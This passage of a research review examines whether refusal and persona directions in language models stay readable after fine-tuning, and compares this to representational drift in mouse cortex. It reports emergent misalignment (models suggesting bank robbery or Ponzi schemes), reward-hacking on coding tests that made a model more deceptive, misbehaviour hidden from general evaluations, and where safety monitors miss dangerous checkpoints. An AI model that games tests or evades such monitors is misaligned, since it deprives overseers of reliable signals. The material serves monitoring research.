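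A few tokens later, at the template's last token, the fine-tunes that weakened refusal kept a median of 0.38 of the separation, compared with 0.87 in the others. The original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, compared with at most 3% at the request. AUROC still stayed at or above 0.981. The gap between the groups' average scores shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the spread of scores grew by a factor of 1.30, but the groups had started so far apart that they still barely overlapped.

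Retention here closely tracked the model's behaviour, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between retention and the rise in harmful compliance across all 138 fine-tunes. Within each of the eight models, every fine-tune that weakened refusal retained less than every one that didn't. Retention can therefore rank the fine-tunes of one model, but a provider couldn't use a single cut-off for all models. Some versions of Gemma retained less than half of the separation while compliance had risen by at most 8 points, and versions of Qwen3-32B retained 0.57 to 0.76 with rises of 11 to 20 points.

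The relation also holds for individual requests. On a scale where the original model's average harmless score is 0 and its average harmful score is 1, harmful requests that the fine-tunes with weakened refusal still refused had a median score of 0.62 at the template's last token. The harmful requests they complied with had a median of 0.39 there, but were still at 0.95 at the request's last token. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. A request about growing resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still advised against it, so a low score makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

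Borderline cases in the original model mostly don't explain which requests got through after fine-tuning. The original model's scores at that token predicted these requests poorly, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.68 across models, while the scores after fine-tuning reached 0.70 to 0.96.

This pattern differs from the uniform offset that some of the evidence on DPO suggested. In Cao's fine-tunes, the harmless requests stayed where they were, while the harmful ones moved by very different amounts. Such an uneven shift could replace some triggers with others, but this did not happen in this data. The probe at the template's last token stopped flagging some harmful requests and did not start flagging any harmless ones.

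### Shrinking signal or turning direction

Any fine-tuning is likely to cause some change at the template's last token, because the model computes the first token of its answer there and all the training data consist of answers. To find out how much a probe would lose for this reason alone, Cao and colleagues trained and froze probes for an unrelated property, whether a request is longer than the median of its group. The table gives median retention for these and several other readouts.

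| Readout | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen harmfulness probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness probe refitted after fine-tuning | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen difference of means at that token | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
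| Frozen harmfulness probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The length probe also deteriorated at the template's last token, so part of the damage is general, but general disruption doesn't explain the link with refusal. The harmfulness probe held up better than the length probe where the fine-tuned model kept refusing, and did much worse than it where refusal weakened. The harmfulness probe also completely separated these two kinds of fine-tune in all eight models, while the length probe did so in only two.

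The refitted linear probes recovered some of the lost separation, reaching 0.67 against 0.38 for the frozen ones, so the direction had drifted. The remaining third was still missing because the activations of harmful and harmless requests had moved closer together relative to their spread.

In most of these models, the difference of means at the template's last token is the refusal direction, or at least what Arditi's method takes it to be. When computed in the original model and held fixed, this direction retained 0.43 of its separation in the models whose refusal weakened. Activations on harmful requests have smaller projections onto this direction than they did in the original model.

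Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) had already tracked this direction during training in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models on reasoning problems and general dialogue, and recomputed r at intervals. Its cosine similarity with the original r fell in all three models, most steeply in the first of ten passes through the data, and the deeper layers consistently drifted strongly. Cao and colleagues also found an early change. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of 200 steps, while harmful compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase.

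A falling cosine is weaker evidence of direction drift than it seems, because r is computed from the inputs. Suppose the difference between the harmful and harmless averages starts at (10, 0), and later layers use only the first coordinate to decide whether to refuse. If fine-tuning changes the difference to (4, 3), the cosine between old and new is 0.8, which suggests that the refusal direction has turned by 37 degrees. But the later layers still use only the first coordinate, where the difference has fallen from 10 to 4. Recomputing r doesn't distinguish this loss of signal from a change in what later layers respond to. Recomputing the direction caused problems in practice for *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which trains models to refuse even after ablation. Directions re-extracted during fine-tuning were unstable and often failed the addition and ablation tests, so the paper uses a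 fixed direction computed in advance.

Du and colleagues then penalised any change in how far each training example's activations lie along the original r. A moderate penalty reduced the success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned Llama 2 from 61% to 29%, with no loss of accuracy on the reasoning task. For Llama 3, the rate fell only from 71% to 63%, though a stronger penalty early in training brought it down to 38%. These results are some evidence that movement along the original direction contributes to the loss of refusal. They don't isolate the effect of that movement, because the penalty acts on every layer and restricts the training in other ways too.

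A probe at the request's last token can use differences in style as well as harmfulness, because Cao's harmful and harmless requests come from different collections. On requests from sources the probes had never seen, retention at this position dropped to 0.84 where refusal weakened. Even before any fine-tuning, the request probe at its original threshold flagged only 27% to 51% of unseen harmful requests, along with 1% to 6% of harmless requests written to look harmful. The template probe flagged 97% to 99% of the harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of the harmless lookalikes. Aligned models often refuse such lookalikes, so the template probe seems to track the model's tendency to refuse more than the content of the request. The request probe is more stable after fine-tuning, but its threshold would need to be reset for unfamiliar requests.

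### Whether the direction still causes refusal

Cao and colleagues ran no intervention and make no causal claim about either token. They leave open whether the change at the template's last token causes the weaker refusal or only accompanies it. The results from the 138 fine-tunes therefore show harmful requests dropping below the old threshold, but not what the old direction does in the new models. One could test this by adding the original r, at its original strength, to the same harmless requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing how often each model refuses.

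Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They removed refusal from six chat models by fine-tuning them on small numbers of harmful examples. Then, as a fine-tuned model ran, they replaced its whole activation at one layer with the original model's activation on the same text. This brought refusal back from a certain depth on, but restored little before that depth. The later layers could still turn an intact activation into a refusal, even though they had been through the same fine-tuning.

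But when the team wrote back only the component along the original refusal direction, little refusal returned on Llama-3.1-8B. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the later layers work as before and harmful requests merely fail to reach far enough along r, because restoring the missing distance should then have restored refusal. Perhaps the direction's effect depends on the rest of the activation, which the attack had also altered. The result may also be specific to Llama-3.1-8B, since in OLMo-2-13B a one-dimensional summary of the full transplant could reproduce the transplant's effect.

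Restoring activation along a single direction can restore refusal when the prompt has suppressed it and the weights are unchanged. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) attacked a version of Gemma 2 9B that had received extra refusal training by scrambling the wording of harmful requests. The attack reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded 82% of the time. Restoring the direction during generation lowered the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. The comparison with Llama is loose because both the model and the attack differ, but it suggests that harmful fine-tuning can do more than stop requests from activating a working refusal direction.

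The results of Coalson and Hong's main experiment are more encouraging about persistence. They wanted a model that keeps refusing when an attacker suppresses its refusal direction, and they trained it in up to ten rounds. At the start of each round, they searched for a direction that induced refusal in the current model when added and reduced refusal when ablated. They then removed this direction and all earlier ones from the model's activations on harmful prompts, and trained the model to refuse anyway. Each direction therefore comes from a different stage of training, and the model's weights kept changing after they found most of them.

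In the final models, they added each of the ten directions by itself to the activations on harmless prompts:

| Final model | Directions that cut compliance below 80% | Directions that cut compliance below 10% | Directions significantly more active on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 of 10 | 4 below 50%, 2 below 10% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

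So a direction's ability to cause refusal can outlast further changes to the weights. It is less clear how much of that ability lasts, because Coalson and Hong don't report the same measurement from when they found each direction. The four to six directions per model that didn't bring compliance below 80% may have weakened since then, or may never have had a strong effect when added alone.

The final models may also be able to refuse without these directions. In Llama 3 8B, deleting all ten at once raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. The training was meant to achieve this, but the problem that Che and Li's results raised for steering tests remains. Steering along a direction can still produce refusals in a model that refuses well without it.

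### Which side each study measured

Together, the studies cover the refusal feature's triggers and its effect, but none measured both for one fixed direction before and after fine-tuning.

| Study | Change to the model | What activates the feature | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galichin and colleagues | Base model to chat model | Compared in both, at different final tokens | Tested in the chat model only |
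| Cao and colleagues | Chat model to harmless fine-tune | Compared in both, at the same tokens | Not tested |
| Du and colleagues | Chat model to harmless fine-tune | Compared in both, by recomputing the direction | Indirect evidence from a training penalty |
| Lee and colleagues (2026) | Chat model to harmful fine-tune | Compared in both, with a frozen probe | Tested after fine-tuning, by restoring activations |
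| Coalson and Hong | Ten rounds of refusal training | Measured in the final model | Tested in the final model |

Cao's result and Coalson and Hong's do not together establish that harmless fine-tuning causes trigger drift, in which harmful requests leave the trigger set while the direction keeps its power. Coalson and Hong rewarded their models for refusing throughout training, which would have helped preserve the link from direction to refusal. Cao's fine-tunes had no such reward, and the relevant ones had lost some of their refusals. The failed restoration in Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the link may not survive in the same form once refusal breaks down. For harmless fine-tuning, the loss of triggers at the template's last token is well established, but it is still an assumption that the direction's effect stays constant.

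## The toxic persona feature in models fine-tuned on bad advice

Research on a different failure comes closer than the refusal studies to measuring both the triggers and the effects of one feature. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general.

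Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause in the activations. They generated bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on one domain at a time. When a user asked for ten ideas for getting money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers in the same domains gave no such replies. A grader judged each model's answers to 44 questions, and the model's score was the share judged malicious, illegal or unethical.

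Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example of bad advice. They took this as a sign that the model already represented something like general misalignment, and that training only had to activate it.

### How the researchers found the latent

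They trained an SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using text from its pre-training. The SAE has 2.1 million *latents*, as they call its features, and keeps 64 active at each token. They then applied it unchanged to the chat model before and after fine-tuning, and narrowed the latents down in three steps:

1. They averaged each latent's activation over the 44 questions in both models and took the difference. They ranked the latents by their average rise across nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously bad advice and one on insecure code.
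2. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest rises and added each one's decoder vector to the original model's activations at every token. The push was 0.4 times the typical size of an activation.
3. For the 40 latents that misaligned the model most, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the strongest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. The ten latents with the largest effect made up the final list.

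Latent 10, named for its rank in the first step, had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. When a prompt offered one wish, the steered model's answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the latent from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Wang and colleagues called this latent the *toxic persona* latent.

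Latent 10 doesn't account for all of the bad behaviour. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mix of bad behaviours, and none matched the effect of a single latent.

### Old triggers and new ones

In the base model, latent 10 activates most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the houses they shot at. In the chat model, its strongest triggers are offensive passages and *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. The latent responds most to jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Everyday instructions barely activated it, and its peak activation separated these role-playing jailbreaks from everyday instructions with an AUROC of 0.96 and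 from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93.

After fine-tuning on bad advice, the latent became more active even on ordinary questions, such as one from a bored user or one about scuba diving without training. For the latents that best steer misalignment, the average activation on any one of the 44 questions accurately distinguished misaligned fine-tunes from aligned ones. Unrelated instructions from the Alpaca dataset worked less well, so the activation may not rise equally on all inputs.

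Training may have this effect because activating latent 10 helps the model predict bad advice, even if nothing else changes. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model with this latent, its prediction error fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice. Any change in earlier layers that activates the latent would therefore reduce the training loss, and if the change isn't specific to the training domain, the latent will also activate on unrelated questions. As with a toxicity neuron whose δ·k is positive, the latent could then gain triggers without losing any.

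This is the strongest of the three cases for trigger drift, because the researchers measured activation in both models and tested the effect in both. The first step of their procedure allows examples to include an answer as well as a question, which could complicate the result if the answers differed. But they also ranked the latents on 100 examples from each training dataset, with both models reading the same text, and latent 10 had the 58th-largest rise in activation out of 2.1 million latents.

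But the steering tests do not establish that the effect stayed the same. Wang and colleagues added the direction to the original model's activations and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations. The results show that the direction influences misalignment in both kinds of model, but not that steering by the same amount changes their logits equally. Subtracting the direction can also do more than cancel the latent's contribution, so the drop in misalignment doesn't show how much of it the latent was causing.

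An average rise in activation is less informative about what triggers the latent than a list of inputs that activate it above a threshold. The researchers looked for the latent's strongest triggers in the base and chat models, but not in the misaligned ones. The latent became more active on ordinary questions, but it may or may not still respond as strongly to quotes from villains.

### Replication in four open-weight models

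Similar features appear in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, using published SAEs. It compared each misaligned fine-tune with one trained on good answers in the same domain, rather than with the original model, to cancel out changes that any medical or legal training would cause. The misaligned models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. In all four models, features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active after misaligned training, and features for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity were less active.

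Of 126 features the team hand-picked from those that had shifted most, 25 induced misalignment when added to an aligned model. Features drawn at random from the same pool almost never did. The strongest of the 25, in Gemma 3, activates on attempts to put the model into an "evil" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% for the worst fine-tune of the same model. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models to about 1%.

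Two results complicate the link between a feature's triggers and its effect. The size of a feature's rise did not predict how much misalignment it caused when added. A feature that strongly misaligned an aligned model also did not necessarily repair a misaligned one. The strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to do so across domains. Fine-tuning may have misaligned those models mainly through other features, or changed what these features do.

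Vetter and colleagues also looked for the origin of the features. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activate each feature, using an open web corpus because the companies don't publish their pre-training data. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases.

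Yet the human-written documents did not cause coherent misalignment. When the researchers cleaned them and paired them with suitable prompts, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced a higher rate, 10.4% in Gemma 3, with under 10% incoherence. The researchers suggest that misaligned fine-tuning attaches a persona from pre-training to the assistant's role rather than teaching a new one. That would fit trigger drift well. But a feature can apparently become more active without the model adopting the persona, so monitoring such features could raise false alarms.

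### Whether the personas themselves degrade

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that fine-tuning can make a model worse at representing different characters and keeping them consistent. They call this *persona-model collapse* and distinguish it from *assistant-persona reweighting*, in which the assistant shifts towards a darker character, as the term "toxic persona" suggests. The two can occur together. Reweighting could involve only trigger drift, while collapse might also change what a persona feature does downstream.

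Four large models role-played 100 characters and answered a 30-item questionnaire about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per item. Each model was tested in its original form and after fine-tuning on either insecure or secure code. GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 in 19% of cases originally, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. A measure of consistency across repeated answers fell by an average of 75% in the insecure versions and 60% in the secure versions, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general. A broad loss of ability probably doesn't explain the rest. No model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell detectably after training on insecure code, and all three versions of GPT-4o got 300 out of 300 on a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

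The insecure models' answers mostly differed from those of original models asked to play toxic characters, which suggests that the insecure models had not simply adopted such a character. Answering as themselves, they still rated care and fairness highly, while the original models playing toxic characters gave both low ratings.

To look for a matching change inside Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente recorded its activations on prompts for 1,000 characters and computed the *participation ratio*:

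PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance between characters along one principal direction. With two directions, variances of 5 and 5 give a ratio of 2, while 9 and 1 give about 1.2. Shifting every character by the same vector leaves the ratio unchanged, so a uniform offset like the one proposed for DPO can't lower it. At the final layer, the insecure version's ratio was 10.5% below the original's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the secure version's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tunes differed by only half a percentage point, and each came from a single training run.

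The change is therefore small and mostly in the later layers, whereas Wang and colleagues read latent 10 at the middle layer of GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's later layers changed in a similar way, the latent could look the same in the SAE but affect the output differently. This is only a possibility, because Costa and Vicente didn't steer any feature and their activation data come from another model.

Self-descriptions are another reason to doubt that every misaligned model has adopted the same character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems.

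### The latent as a warning signal

A monitor can be useful without a complete account of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. When only 5% of the data was bad, latent 10's activation rose substantially for both insecure code and health advice, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health and 75% for code.

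Some of this head start is expected, because an average activation can rise gradually while the misalignment score counts only answers that a grader places above a cut-off. The comparison is also between finished models trained on different mixtures, so it doesn't show that the latent rises earlier within a single training run. The researchers chose the latent because it rose in misaligned models and caused misalignment, which partly explains its success on similar fine-tunes.

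After training on examples of cheating at programming tests, GPT-4o scored zero on the 44 questions, but latent 10 was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests found that the cheating model had become more deceptive, so the latent's activity reflected a change that the main evaluation missed. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o was trained on human-written answers and gave some misaligned replies as it became less coherent, but latent 10 was not very active. The latent seems to track one cause of bad answers and miss at least one other.

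### A monitor built from seven trait directions

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested fixed directions on training runs that weren't used to build the monitor. They used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired each instruction with 30 questions. The mean difference in activations between the two sets gave the trait's direction. They chose the layer by steering the original model, which gave some evidence of the directions' effects before fine-tuning, but they didn't repeat the steering test afterwards.

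Every ten training steps, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and measures how far the average activation h̄ has moved along each direction since the start:

Δs_t = (h̄_now − h̄_start) · d_t

A *random forest*, which averages many decision trees, turns the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The researchers fitted a separate forest for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using LoRA runs on four datasets for which they had measured the models' behaviour. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and the monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

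On 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. Seven random directions missed 44% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for traits such as humour and formality missed 37%. A single "evil persona" direction, the closest comparison to latent 10, missed only 3.7% but flagged 25.5% of the safe checkpoints. (The team also tried an SAE, but with 256 features it is no test of a dictionary of 2.1 million.)

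Using several directions helps because harmless training moves the activations too. About 79% of the variation in the seven numbers lay along one combined axis, towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. But two Llama runs that moved equally far along this axis gave 4.0% and 29.2% misaligned answers. The researchers also trained models on either reckless or sensible replies to the same prompts about extreme sports. The sensible replies moved Llama 72% as far as the reckless ones, but the Llama model trained on them gave no misaligned answers. The monitor raised no alarm on any of the final models trained on sensible replies.

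The alarm gives little advance notice. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the 6% crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It would mainly be useful for deciding when to run a full behavioural evaluation, which requires many more resources.

How well the monitor works in other settings depends on how closely they match the runs used for fitting:

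| Setting | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New datasets, same models, LoRA | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Same models, all weights trained | 21.7% | 0% | 0.931 |
| Phi-4 14B, monitor fitted on the smaller models | 0% | 7.4% | 0.992 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, monitor fitted on the smaller models | 100% | 0% | 0.832 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, monitor refitted on this model | 16.4% | 0% | 0.930 |
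| Models already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% | not reported |

The scores often still rank checkpoints well when the threshold no longer works. When all the weights are trained, the movement levels off within ten steps instead of about sixty, and the old threshold is too high. Even rewording the instructions that define the traits raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8%, with almost no change in AUROC. When the researchers removed both the harmful advice and the extreme sports examples from the fitting data, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice datasets, largely because this left few or no dangerous runs for three of the four models.

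The monitor's failure on models that start out misaligned is unsurprising, because it measures change from the starting point, and most of the change has happened by then. Refitting the monitor helped only partly. With the danger threshold raised to 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones.

Nghiem and colleagues fitted their monitor to the behaviour of fine-tuned models rather than to labels on the inputs. This avoids the mistake in the two-dimensional example, where the probe kept detecting input A after the model stopped refusing it. The monitor can work even if no one has proved that each direction kept its effect, as long as the relation between movement and misbehaviour stays similar from one run to the next.

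The monitor's reliance on neutral prompts is harder to fix by refitting. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which Dubiński and colleagues trained models to misbehave only in certain contexts. Diluting the bad data or later fine-tuning on harmless data hid the misalignment from general evaluations, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training. Wang and colleagues may have seen something similar. Fine-tuning their insecure-code model on correct health advice cut its misalignment to 0.5% within 35 steps, but latent 10 stayed above its original level. If fine-tuning confines the feature's new triggers to a narrow context, a monitor that averages over 115 unrelated prompts could miss them.

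## Changing neurons and stable behaviour in mouse cortex and hippocampus

Studies of fine-tuned models usually compare two versions of a model or a few checkpoints, but neuroscientists can record the same few hundred brain cells in one animal for a month or more while it repeats a task it has already mastered. Many of the cells change what they respond to, yet the animal performs as well as before. This change is called representational drift, and recordings of it can show how long a decoder with fixed weights stays accurate.

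A neuron's *tuning* is the relation between its activity and something in the world or in the animal's behaviour, such as the animal's position in a maze. Tuning corresponds to a feature's trigger set in a language model.

*Place cells* are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Each one fires mainly when the animal is in one spot, called the cell's *place field*. Different cells have different fields, so researchers can tell where the animal is from the activity of a large group of cells.

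Most of the studies below use *calcium imaging*. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires. The neurons carry a protein that glows in response to the calcium, and a microscope films the glow.

### Parietal cortex over a month

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed neurons in five mice for about a month. The neurons were in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into what it does. Each mouse ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls at the start were white or black, the next stretch looked the same on every trial, and at the junction the mouse had to turn left after white and right after black to get a reward. The mice were experts at the task before the recordings began, and their performance mostly stayed at that level.

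The mice needed this area for the task. In a separate group of mice, the researchers used light to inhibit it on some trials, and the share of correct turns fell from about 85% to just above chance. Inhibition reduced accuracy when applied in the first half of a trial but had no significant effect in the second half.

On any given day, about 29% of the active neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial better than chance. Only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Rule, Loback and colleagues reanalysed the recordings in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020) and reported that 60% of the neurons with strong location tuning had changed that tuning after two weeks, and 80% over 30 days.

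To check whether the mice had simply started to behave differently, Driscoll's team fitted a model that predicted each neuron's activity from the mouse's position, running, trial type and rewards. A model fitted on one day predicted well on neighbouring days, but after several weeks it did no better than one that ignored these variables. After about 20 days, a neuron with a well-described relation to behaviour was more likely to have lost or switched that relation than kept it.

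The population as a whole hardly changed. Each day a similar fraction of cells had a preferred spot in the maze, and a new decoder trained each day identified the trial type about equally well. A decoder trained only once got worse as time passed but stayed above chance for weeks, and it did better when it used more cells.

The decoder kept working because most of the changing neurons gained or lost a preference, while only 4.7% reversed one. Suppose a decoder adds up 100 cells, each contributing +1 on white trials and −1 on black ones. If 60 cells lose their preference and contribute nothing, the score on white trials falls from 100 to 40, and the decoder's output is still correct. If the same 60 cells reversed, the score would be −20 and the output would be wrong. Cells that acquire a preference later disturb the decoder little, because they received almost no weight in training.

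The team also taught two of the mice extra cues, which is the closest the experiment comes to fine-tuning. Neurons that responded to a new cue were more likely than others to have responded recently to the old ones. Activity changed faster within a session while the mice were learning, but the rate of drift from day to day stayed about the same. So the drift doesn't seem to be a by-product of learning new cues, though this evidence comes from only two mice.

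### Two ways for a readout to survive

Write z for the vector of firing rates in some situation, and suppose that a later brain area, or an outside decoder, computes w·z with fixed weights w. Weeks later the same situation produces z + d, and the output becomes

w·(z + d) = w·z + w·d

If w·d = 0, the output stays the same and the reader doesn't have to adjust. The changes d that satisfy this condition make up the null space of w. With N neurons, the null space has N − 1 dimensions, so the activity of a large population can drift in many directions without affecting the output. If the drift differs between situations, the condition has to hold in each one.

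The other possibility is a rotation of the whole code, which turns every z into Rz. A rotation satisfies RᵀR = I, so it preserves the distance between any two situations:

|Rz₁ − Rz₂| = |R(z₁ − z₂)| = |z₁ − z₂|

The old readout now computes w·Rz, which generally differs from w·z. A reader that has changed its weights to Rw recovers the original output, since

(Rw)·(Rz) = wᵀRᵀRz = w·z

Two neurons are enough to show both cases. In the rotation example, each neuron's activity is measured relative to its average, so it can be negative.

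| | White before | Black before | White after | Black after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space drift: activity | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 4) | (1, 0) |
| Old readout, w = (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Quarter turn: activity | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| Old readout, w = (1, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated readout, Rw = (0, 1) | | | 2 | −2 |

With null-space drift, neuron 1 goes from preferring white to preferring black, and neuron 2 starts firing on white trials. Someone who recorded only neuron 1 would conclude that the code had reversed, but a readout that adds the two rates gives the same output as before. The distance between the two situations has grown from 3 to about 4.1, so null-space drift can distort the layout of the code without affecting this readout.

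The quarter turn keeps the distance between white and black at 4 but makes the old readout useless. A half turn would be worse, because the old readout would then give the opposite answer every time. A rotation is therefore a form of direction drift. The two cases can overlap, since a rotation that leaves w in place (Rw = w) doesn't affect the old readout either.

Driscoll and colleagues point out that drift can fall mostly in the null space even if no mechanism steers it there. A random change in N dimensions has on average 1/N of its squared length along any one direction, which is 1% for 100 neurons. But small errors along the readout direction w can accumulate over many days. A brain area also has to supply more than one readout, and a change that doesn't affect one may disturb another.

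### How well fixed decoders held up

A choice between left and right is an easy test for a fixed decoder, because the score can shrink a lot before its sign changes. Rule and colleagues set a harder test by using Driscoll's recordings to estimate the mouse's position, speed and view angle, which vary continuously.

A linear decoder fitted and tested on the same day located the mouse with an average error of 47 cm, in a maze 4.5 m long where guessing gives an error of about 1.5 m. The decoder's error on earlier or later days increased with the number of days between fitting and testing.

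They then fitted a single decoder to all the days together, using 7 to 10 sessions from each of four mice, spread over 7 to 15 days. This decoder performed slightly but significantly worse than a separate decoder for each day. In one mouse, the single decoder's error was about 47 cm, roughly a third of the chance level. So one fixed set of weights would have worked throughout.

This is weaker support for a frozen monitor than it may seem, because the researchers fitted the multi-day decoder to excerpts from the later days as well as the early ones. Someone who builds a monitor on the first day doesn't have the later data. Choosing the most useful neurons at the start wouldn't have solved the problem, because at most 1% of cells were consistently among the top tenth for decoding. Even among the cells with the most stable tuning, few were consistently reliable.

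The team tested whether the drift stays in the null space by measuring how closely each day-to-day change in average activity aligned with the directions that encode position. Their index is 0 for randomly oriented drift and 1 for drift entirely along the strongest coding direction. It averaged 0.15, with a range of 0.11 to 0.24. For random drift, the 95th percentile of the index was between 0.06 and 0.10. The drift aligned more closely with the directions in which activity varies from trial to trial, with an average of 0.36.

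An index of 0.15 means that drift affects the coding directions more than random changes would. It doesn't mean that 15% of the drift falls outside the null space, because the scale is relative to chance and to the strongest direction. Drift of this kind could make a fixed decoder less accurate, but the multi-day decoder did better on the real data than on simulated data with random drift of matched size. This may be because real drift is confined to relatively few dimensions. In three of the four mice, the simulation matched the real data once the researchers restricted its drift to between 14 and 26 dimensions, around a fifth of the total. A decoder can then find weights that avoid much of the drift, if it has data showing which directions the drift takes.

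Rule and colleagues conclude that the remaining drift would eventually make any readout with fixed weights fail, but that a readout could keep working by adjusting its weights modestly. The conclusion about fixed weights is an extrapolation, since the recordings for this analysis cover at most 15 days, but it agrees with the steady decline of the one-day decoders.

### Evidence for rotation across the cortex

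If drift is mostly a rotation, the distances between the activity patterns for different situations should stay the same while individual neurons change. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*. Six mice walked through a physical figure-of-eight maze while docked to a robotic arm that carried a microscope. Over 47 days and up to 14 sessions per mouse, the team recorded more than 110,000 neurons in the visual, motor, somatosensory and retrosplenial cortex, the last of which has a role in navigation.

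They divided the maze into 36 stretches and calculated the population's average activity in each. The correlation between activity in the same stretch was 0.466 for neighbouring sessions and 0.117 for the sessions furthest apart. The pattern of similarities among the stretches was far more stable, with a correlation across sessions that averaged 0.957 and declined by only 3.5% over the whole period.

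Next they searched for the rotation, with reflections allowed, that best mapped one session's activity onto another's. This alignment raised the average correlation from 0.334 to 0.979. The same procedure on shuffled data reached 0.497, which is a fairer baseline than 0.334, and 0.979 is still well above it.

However, this high score largely reflects the stable pattern of similarities among the 36 positions. When there are more neurons than positions, a rotation or reflection can match two sets of 36 vectors exactly whenever the inner products within one set equal the corresponding ones in the other. The 36 vectors also span at most 36 of the space's hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the data can't show that everything else the cortex encodes rotated in the same way.

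The four areas drifted at nearly the same rate, with correlations falling by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) over 9 to 10 sessions, or roughly a month. When one area changed more than expected between two sessions, the others usually did too, with a mean correlation of 0.664 between areas. This pattern persisted after the researchers removed the part of the drift they could predict from the mice's position, speed and acceleration and the forces the mice applied to the arm.

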